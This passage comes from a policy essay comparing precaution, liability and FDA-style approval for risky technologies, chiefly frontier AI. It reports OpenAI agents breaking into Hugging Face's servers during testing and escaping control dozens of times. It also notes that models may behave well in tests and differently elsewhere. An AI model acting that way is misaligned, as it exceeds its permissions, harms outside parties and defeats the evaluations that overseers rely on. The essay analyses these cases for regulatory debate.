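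Now suppose waiting provides no new information. Deploying after the delay is worth 10 − 0.02H, which is always 10 less than deploying immediately. Immediate deployment is therefore the best choice until H reaches 1,000, and beyond that the technology should never be deployed.

| Size of harm (H) | Deploy now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | Never deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
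| 400 | 12 | 9.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 800 | 4 | 9.8 | −6 | 0 |
| 1,200 | −4 | 9.8 | −14 | 0 |

In the middle row, where the harm is 800, the technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since deploying it is worth 4 and never deploying it is worth nothing. Yet waiting is worth more than twice as much as deploying if people learn something during the delay. If they don't, they lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing.

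Research rarely reveals the whole truth. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but detects only a share d of dangerous technologies. Waiting is then better than deploying immediately once the harm H exceeds 500/d + 10. If the test detects 80 percent of dangerous technologies, that threshold is 635. If it detects only half, waiting is never the best option, because any harm large enough to make waiting better than deploying now also makes never deploying better than waiting. A regulator who wants a pause therefore has to say what people will learn during it and how reliable the findings will be.

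The harm also has to be hard to reverse. In the Pfizer case, for example, the European court considered antibiotic resistance virtually irreversible. If people can withdraw a product at the first sign of trouble and repair the damage, they keep most of their options even after deploying it. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug is approved.

### A model of slow adoption

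Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology that can spread through a whole economy, with generative AI as their main case. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that use it will be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harm learning. The more capable the technology is, the more damage its misuse does.

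As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. Let μ be the probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ the yearly rate at which a danger, if there is one, comes to light. Then μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, which is proportional to μ. Sectors where misuse would do less damage adopt first.

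In their illustration, μ, the probability that the technology is dangerous, starts at 20 percent, and a danger takes 20 years on average to appear. The probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should optimally take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60.

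Faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, but only if the damage it could do is larger than its output. This is partly because the possible damage also grows faster, and partly because when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

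The exact figures deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and such surveys do not include the reasoning behind the answers. The 60-year path also depends heavily on a growth rate just below the model's 4 percent discount rate. A permanent stream of damage counts for about 71 times its first-year value at 2.6 percent growth and 500 times at 3.8 percent.

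Their result about private firms is more robust. A firm that bears only part of the damage adopts a technology too early, whatever the exact numbers. A tax could correct this if officials knew the likely damage in each sector. If they had only a rough idea, they could let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait, a policy Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

The case for going slowly depends most on the model's assumption that people learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption, but they acknowledge that early use might increase the risk or might teach people how to use the technology safely. If people learn mainly by using the technology, a society that holds back for decades may learn little in that time,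 as in the version of the example where people learn nothing by waiting.

### How often has precaution been a mistake?

Critics of the precautionary principle say that it leads governments to regulate many risks that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner (2013) checked this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report. From a literature search and interviews with experts, they collected 88 cases that somebody had called false positives. They accepted a case only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

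Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the 88 cases to be real false alarms. They classed 28 as real risks, including acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer, and 32 as unresolved. In 11 cases, including the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, no government had regulated. They thought the critics had defined the risk too narrowly in seven cases, and that the real issue in the other six was a trade-off between two risks.

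One of the four was saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. The United States required warning labels on it in 1977, but scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. Another was food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria. American regulators withdrew approval for irradiating bacon in 1968 after studies suggested harm to animals, and they approved no new uses until the 1980s. The other two were a decision to plant extra corn in 1971, for fear that a crop disease would again destroy much of the harvest, and the swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976.

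The vaccination campaign shows how a precaution can do harm. A new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the program over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The expected epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have let the government decide later whether to use it. Other officials reasonably worried that distribution would then take too long for the vaccine to help.

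Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. Their review shows that many popular examples are wrong or unproven, but not how often precautionary rules are mistaken. Its cases came from critics' lists, mostly in a few books, rather than from a sample of all precautionary rules, so four out of 88 is not an error rate. Counting only the cases they classed as real or false gives four out of 32, or one in eight, but that figure also depends on which examples the critics chose. Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, meaning failures to regulate real risks. But the editors of the agency's earlier volume had selected its false negatives, so the two collections can't be used to compare how common each error is.

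The definition also favors their conclusion. A rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk does not count as a false positive, and neither does a rule against an unresolved risk, however long it lasts. They classify the risks of genetically modified organisms and mobile phones as unresolved, and a critic could reply that it is almost impossible to prove either harmless. They also say that critics of the American halt in building nuclear plants defined the risk too narrowly. One reason they give is that reactors are expensive, but that has no bearing on whether the fear of accidents was justified.

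Any such review would miss the benefits of products that a rule stopped people from developing, because nobody can list them. The irradiation case offers rare evidence of such benefits, since the U.S. Department of Agriculture estimated that the benefits of irradiating food would be more than twice the costs. Hansen and Tickner answer that better hygiene could have achieved the same result, but they do not show that it did.

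### When rules prevent learning

Restrictions can also stop people from finding out whether a risk is real. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), the blogger prof serious, a chartered engineer who works on complex software, describes a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that then preserve it. He also fears that early rules become built into technical systems and continue to have effects after lawmakers repeal them. He accepts codes and standards for failures with a credible technical basis, but objects to rules based on conjecture about what a technology might become.

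James Lewis makes a related complaint in *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. He says governments are restricting AI based on predicted harm, and that this will choke innovation. His main evidence is that France and Germany have grown at a quarter of the rate of the United States and China, a gap he blames on European digital regulation. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation, if only because China started from a much lower income and had more room to catch up.

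The circle described by Prof Serious is a more serious problem, and it follows from how the value of waiting is calculated. If only use can reveal a danger, banning use is a poor way to learn about it. But the problem depends on the rule, because a duty to test a product and publish the results produces evidence that might not otherwise exist. This was Sachs's point about making firms investigate.

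Regulators can also allow a small trial. In the earlier example, suppose a trial in a tenth of the economy for one period yields a tenth of the benefit, risks a tenth of the harm and reveals whether the technology is harmful. The trial is worth 1 + 9.8 − 0.002H. If the harm, H, is 800, that comes to 9.2, compared with 4 for full deployment and 0 for a permanent ban. Waiting would be slightly better if regulators could learn the truth without any use of the technology, but that may be impossible. The calculation fails if a small trial can cause the whole harm, as the release of a single self-replicating organism might.

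Prof serious would rather have governments set up an observatory for new technologies. It would collect data on their use and reports of incidents and near misses, and pass these directly to bodies that can quickly restrict a use or require changes. He wants officials to act on tests and near misses before anyone is hurt. A government would probably have to require companies to report that information, so even this alternative involves some preventive regulation. The observatory suits harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination by hiring software, because officials can step in after the first cases. For a harm that arrives all at once, they would have to rely on the tests and near misses alone.

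## Preventive rules compared with liability after harm

A government unwilling to restrict a product in advance can still make the company that produces it pay for any harm it causes. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care, and officials don't have to work out which precautions it should take. But some companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, and others have good reason to think nobody will sue them.

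### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the standard economic comparison in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice between liability and safety rules depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

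A company usually knows more than a regulator about its product and what precautions would cost, so the regulator may demand a useless precaution or overlook a cheap one. This favors liability, except where understanding the risk takes research that no single company has a reason to pay for. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit safe factories too.

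The case for preventive rules is stronger when a company lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes or may never be sued for it. Victims may not sue if the harm takes decades to appear, has several possible causes, or costs each of them too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In either case, the company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, so it takes too little care.

Shavell thought societies broadly follow this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and writing direct rules for major health and environmental hazards. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he concluded that using both is generally best.

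### When the injurer cannot pay

Suppose a firm has assets of $1 billion and runs a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. A $50 million safety measure that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $500 million in expected harm, ten times its cost. But it would save the firm only $5 million in expected payments, so a firm that considers only money would not buy it.

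A precaution that lowers the probability of harm by Δp is worth Δp × H to society, where H is the harm, and Δp × A to the firm, where A is the firm's assets. The firm's incentive is therefore A/H of what it should be, or 1 percent in this example. If there is also an even chance that nobody will sue successfully, the incentive falls to 0.5 percent.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. The figures above assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the safety measure would save it the whole $10 million. That doubles the incentive but still leaves it far below the measure's $50 million cost.

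The firm is also unlikely to insure itself voluntarily. A fair premium for full coverage would be $1 billion, which is everything the firm owns, while its expected cost without insurance is only $10 million. If the government made insurance compulsory, the firm would go ahead only if the activity was worth more than its expected harm. But insurance can make a firm careless about precautions that insurers can't observe. Insurers can check whether a power company has installed a safety device and charge it less if it has. If they can't tell how well it trains its operators, a fully insured company has little financial reason to train them well.

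Shavell considers other remedies, all of them imperfect. A minimum-asset requirement would exclude some firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Courts can make a parent company pay, or the state can threaten managers with prison. Safety rules control a firm's conduct directly, whatever its assets, but they work only if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

### The Price-Anderson Act

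Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy that insurance, promised up to $500 million more in government money, and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two.

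Congress later replaced the government's share with an industry pool. As of 2024, the operator of a large plant had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident did more damage than that, every operator in the country would have to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool came to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

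The pool gives every operator a financial stake in the others' safety. It is also far larger than the industry has needed so far, since insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But it would not cover the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at roughly $70 billion, more than four times the American limit.

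Whether the cap is a subsidy depends on the alternative. Compared with full liability, it is one, because the operator pays no premium for damage above the limit, which victims or taxpayers would bear. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage beyond the cap, the subsidy is worth $100,000 a year. At one in 10,000, it is worth $10 million. But without the act, a utility's payments would stop at bankruptcy, and one with $200 million in assets could pay only a small fraction of what the pool provides. Every limited company gets this kind of subsidy when it risks causing more damage than its assets could cover.

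*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI developers to document how they manage risk and suggests that a federal body certify their practices. It cites the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, as evidence that a cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The Act is doubtful evidence for this, because reactor operators needed a government license and had to follow federal safety rules. A cap like the Act's, about $16 billion, could even make an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars less careful, because the company would have much more to lose without it.

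### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability with approval before release and with the power to order a product off the market. In its model, a firm tests a product that may be good or bad for society, then releases or abandons it, and people continue to learn about it after release. Without regulation, the firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it releases the product immediately and never withdraws it.

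The best combination depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none does, making the firm pay for all the harm is enough, because it then bears all the gains and losses. If outsiders benefit too, full liability makes the firm overcautious. Suppose a good product is worth 10 to society, of which the firm keeps 4, and a bad one does a net harm of 10. Leaving aside what people might learn later, releasing the product benefits society on average if it is more than 50 percent likely to be good. Under full liability, the firm gains on average only if that probability is above about 71 percent. Reducing the penalty so that the firm loses only 4 on a bad product would lower its threshold to 50 percent, but the firm would still receive only 40 percent of the value of testing, and would test too little.

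A withdrawal order costs the firm less than damages do, so it discourages testing less. Approval prevents a hasty release, but the firm still decides how much testing to pay for. When outsiders gain little, the firm tests too much, because it profits from approval and bears no loss if the product turns out badly. Henry and colleagues would add liability in that case, but would drop it and make approval more lenient when outsiders gain a lot, to encourage firms to develop such products. They see roughly this pattern in practice, with the law relying on liability for most consumer products, a mixture of the two for aircraft, and mainly approval for drugs.

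A frontier model that speeds up medical research would bring large benefits to outsiders, so this reasoning seems to favor lenient approval without liability. But it assumes that a regulator can withdraw a harmful product, and a regulator cannot effectively withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. It also assumes that testing is costly but harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

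### Which AI harms suit liability

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient is injured. The hospital knows how its staff used the system and can probably pay, and the patient knows whom to sue. All of Shavell's factors favor liability here, although a court may have to decide whether the hospital or the developer was at fault.

While the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) proposed liability as the main way to regulate AI in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*. They argued that officials could not trace every harmful output to its cause. Under liability, a company would need to know what data it had used and how to retrain a system that broke the law. They proposed dividing responsibility between developers and deployers (businesses that use a system) according to where the harm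 originated.

American states are already using general law this way. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were suing OpenAI by November 2026 over claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia or coached people to kill themselves. Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, relies on negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer protection law, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which resembles Shavell's idea of extending liability to others who control the injurer's actions.

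Harm spread across many people is harder to address through liability. Suppose chatbots raise the number of cases of a mental illness in some region from 100 to 130 a year, which makes them responsible for 23 percent of the cases. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If nothing distinguishes the 30 extra cases from the rest, all 130 people lose and the company pays nothing. A regulator could act on the total, much as the EPA restricted leaded gasoline when nobody could trace the source of the lead in a particular person's blood.

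The main obstacle to relying on liability for a catastrophe is that the developer may be unable to pay. A leading developer might be able to pay for $100 billion in harm, but a start-up with almost no assets could cause the same harm by modifying a downloaded model. If a disaster killed most of humanity, no functioning court would remain to award damages. Developers would still know more than regulators about such risks, which is a reason to require developers to test and disclose rather than have officials design their safeguards.

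### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of new AI rules argue that general law already makes companies take care. Kierans and colleagues support part of this argument, although they want more regulation. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is customary. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find an AI company negligent for ignoring a voluntary safety standard, even if its competitors ignored it too.

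But the cargo owners could prove their loss and connect it to the missing radio. Someone suing an AI company has to show that a skipped test would have revealed the fault and that fixing it would have prevented the injury, often with evidence that only the company has. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but abandoned it in early 2025.

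American lawmakers proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability that year. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law for defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if they publish certain technical information. A right to sue does not help much if the defendant is insolvent, a problem the AI LEAD Act would leave largely unsolved.

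Compulsory insurance might do more than liability alone. An article from the Cato Institute argues that insurance can substitute for regulation, because government regulators on average have no information advantage and are not paid for performance. This is plausible for car accidents, where insurers have millions of past claims. For a hypothetical risk, insurers have no claims to study and would have to rely on the same tests and expert judgment as a regulator. Some companies are trying to use insurance this way on a small scale, such as AIUC, a start-up launched in 2025 that sells insurance for AI agents and audits them against its own safety standard.

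The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to use liability before a catastrophe happens. When a company causes a modest harm that could have been enormous, the court would add punitive damages for the risk. For example, if the company ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion in harm, the court could add $100 million. The company would pay while it still had the money. However, a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, which is the same problem regulators face.

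### California's suit against OpenAI

California tried to use existing law to address this kind of risk when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state public nuisance and unfair business practices laws, neither of which mentions AI. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants penalties, the profits from the allegedly unlawful practices, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical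 and independent reports.

Lack of information is a bigger obstacle to holding OpenAI liable than insolvency or causation, since OpenAI can probably afford the penalties and investigators know whose agents carried out the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of states that also demanded information. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would have entitled the states to those details without a lawsuit.

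The suit also blurs the line between liability and preventive regulation. Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California is asking a judge to order safer practices to protect against future and possibly much larger harms. The judge would need to decide which safeguards are adequate, a technical question that a specialized agency might answer better. An order would also bind only OpenAI, although the company says every major lab faces the same problem.

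## Drug approval and the burden of proof

A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a new medicine. Congress imposed such duties on drug companies in stages, and the main ones followed deaths and injuries. Even so, people who want stricter AI rules often cite drug law as proof that governments can act before harm occurs.

### Laws that followed disasters

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could inspect drugs already on sale and remove those that broke the law, but companies did not have to test a drug for safety before selling it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that by the 1930s most people who dealt with the act thought it was obsolete but disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. A new bill sat in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a history by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

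In 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug that it hoped would appeal to children. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture. The elixir killed 105 patients, according to the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the bottles contained what the company said they did, and its only offense was calling the product an "elixir", a word the law reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

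In 1938 Congress passed the stalled bill, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The default still favored them, because a drug could normally go on sale after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it out of American pharmacies because she wanted more evidence of its safety. But about 20,000 Americans took it in a clinical trial that the FDA did not regulate, and an FDA account attributes birth defects in 17 infants born in the United States to the drug.

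In 1962 both houses of Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Manufacturers now had to show that a drug was safe, prove through well-controlled studies that it worked, and report serious side effects after it went on sale. The FDA also had to approve each new drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the agency didn't object in time.

Only part of the new law addressed what had gone wrong with thalidomide. Stricter rules for trials might have prevented many of the American injuries. But thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to reform the drug industry before the scandal, and the scandal gave him the votes.

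This history supports less than its admirers often claim. Regulators do not wait for each new drug to kill someone, but Congress presumed that an untested drug might be dangerous because untested drugs had already poisoned people. An earlier law, the 1902 act requiring licenses for vaccines and similar products, also followed the deaths of children who had received contaminated diphtheria antitoxin.

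Drug law is therefore a good precedent for testing the next product when similar products have done harm. That applies to AI agents that might break into computer systems, since OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face, but not to extinction, which no technology has caused. For harms without precedent, the elixir case supports only the claim that delay can be dangerous, because lawmakers already knew the 1906 act was inadequate when the elixir killed 105 people.

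### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

In Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, approval regulation means that a regulator requires a firm to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. For a drug, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to try the drug on people.
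2. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose.
3. In Phase II, they give it to patients with the disease, to see whether it appears to work and what side effects it has.
4. In Phase III, they test it on a larger number of patients, often assigning some at random to a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. The company submits a huge file with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. The FDA approves the drug, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
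6. After approval, the FDA may require further trials, known as Phase IV. It also monitors reports of side effects, and can change the label or take the drug off the market.

The burden of proof is demanding, but drug companies can meet it because they have to prove only a limited claim about a defined use, by methods they know in advance. Chemotherapy damages healthy cells, for example, but the FDA approves it when the benefit to patients with a particular cancer outweighs the damage.

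The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company follows the FDA's rules for trials because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also earns most of its profit from its newest drugs, so it wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge the next one. The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments (31 percent).

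Regulators also take shortcuts, because it can take years to observe whether a drug helps patients live longer. In some fields of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on substitute measures such as tumor shrinkage. A substitute is useful only if it predicts the outcome regulators care about, which doctors can check later by following patients.

### The cost of a strict regulator

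Doctors can often identify patients whom an approved drug has harmed, but economists have to estimate the deaths that an abandoned drug would have prevented, because nobody can tell which patients it would have saved.

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of the 1962 amendments. He used earlier data to relate the number of new drugs each year to the previous size of the prescription market, and predicted how many would have appeared without the amendments. He predicted almost no decline, but the actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

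Peltzman's method attributes the whole gap to the law, which probably overstates the law's effect. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, American rules still halved the productivity of research. But Britain was introducing its own safety reviews in those years, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

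In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the resulting faster access to drugs was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. They reached the first figure indirectly, by calculating the economic value of faster approval and converting it into years of life.

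Deadlines may have made reviews less careful. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed their data. If both results are right, hiring reviewers is a safer way to reduce delay than hurrying them.

How strict a regulator should be depends on the disease. By convention, a trial should give a useless drug no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat looked for the threshold that would minimize the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. They used American data on death and disability to compare the side effects of a useless drug with the damage done by an untreated disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually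 fatal and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than the usual one.

A simplified example shows why the difference can be so large. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, half of which work, and each trial is large enough that a drug that works passes 90 percent of the time at the usual threshold. About one useless drug passes and five good ones fail. If the regulator loosens the threshold to 25 percent, about 12 useless drugs pass, but almost no good ones fail. The looser rule is better if rejecting a good drug does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one. That is easy to believe for pancreatic cancer, but not for a mild illness that doctors can already treat.

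The same logic would favor different thresholds for different AI risks. But in the drug approval model, a wrong approval harms the patients who take the drug. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, the weapon could harm millions of people, most of whom would never have used the AI model, which is a reason for a much stricter threshold. Setting a threshold also requires knowing how often a dangerous model would pass the test, and nobody knows this for the worst risks.

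### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because of several conditions that people rarely notice. Regulators can identify the product and the firms that make it, measure the risks, and observe development and testing. In 2024 they found that frontier models met these conditions poorly but thought this could change, and it partly has.

A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who take it. A model is harder to define because people can retrain it or connect it to other software, which may change what it can do. Safeguards matter too. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable in 2026 after the government imposed export controls, and later brought it back with new guardrails that more often passed requests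 to weaker models. A regulator would therefore have to approve a model together with its safeguards, and decide which later changes need a new review. Drug law similarly requires a company to get further approval to market an old drug for a new use.

The firms are easier to identify. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reports that by May 2026 five of them (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. High training costs help keep the number of such companies small. But once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and modify it, and a regulator has no list of those people.

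Measuring the risks is the hardest condition to meet. Drug regulators know many of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each occurs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about one in 1,000. Testers can run an AI model far more than 3,000 times at little cost, but the results apply only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. A liver reacts to a drug the same way during a trial as afterward. Carpenter and Ezell warn that advanced models, by contrast, may learn in training to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

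AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* goes further, arguing that AI involves uncertainty rather than measurable risk, so no government program could certify a model as safe. It gives the example of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as facts), which developers still can't eliminate. But drug companies can't eliminate side effects either. The FDA needs to know how common and serious those effects are, and testers can similarly measure how often a model hallucinates.

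Measurement of some AI dangers has improved since 2024. Anthropic showed that its model Mythos could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, a skill that testers can observe directly. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted in October that OpenAI had held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. But no accepted test yet exists for the risk that people lose control of a much more capable system. Carpenter and Ezell considered the lack of good indicators for catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle to approval, and this remains true for the risk of losing control.

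Regulators can now see more of the testing. CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. But companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI had only about 30 employees. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. California's dispute with OpenAI over its records shows how much a company can withhold when no law requires it to report.

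Drugs and AI models pose different risks during development. A drug company can't easily sell a secret medicine, because doctors and insurers would have to know about it, and a drug that stays in the laboratory harms few people. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center operators may notice it, but the model can do damage before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use models internally. She argued that barriers to release would not address those risks and would delay outsiders' access to the models.

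Her objection applies to a system that checks models only at release. Drug law also requires permission earlier, before a company gives a drug to the first volunteer. The equivalent for AI would be a review before a company lets a new model act on its own inside the company's network, or before it runs tests that could harm outsiders. Such a rule would regulate more of a company's research than most proposals for an "FDA for AI" would.

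### The proposals of 2026

Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said on May 6, 2026 that the White House was studying an executive order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. Under the order, he said, these models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the aim as protecting business and government networks. The White House soon softened its position, and the order that Trump signed in June called for voluntary testing.

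In a podcast that October, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton made a broader proposal, which Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports as a call for an FDA-style approval system. Hinton pointed out that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and costs on the order of a billion dollars. He thought AI companies should face at least that requirement. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, presents this as moving the burden of proof from society to the developer. Hinton did not want to stop AI, and he compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

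The two proposals differ in how hard the proof would be. Hassett was worried about hacking, which testers can measure fairly well, though a model that passed hacking tests could still be unsafe in other ways. Hinton's concerns include systems that escape human control. If Congress required proof today that no future system could do so, no honest company could supply it, and the requirement would amount to a ban.

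### Delay, favoritism and speech

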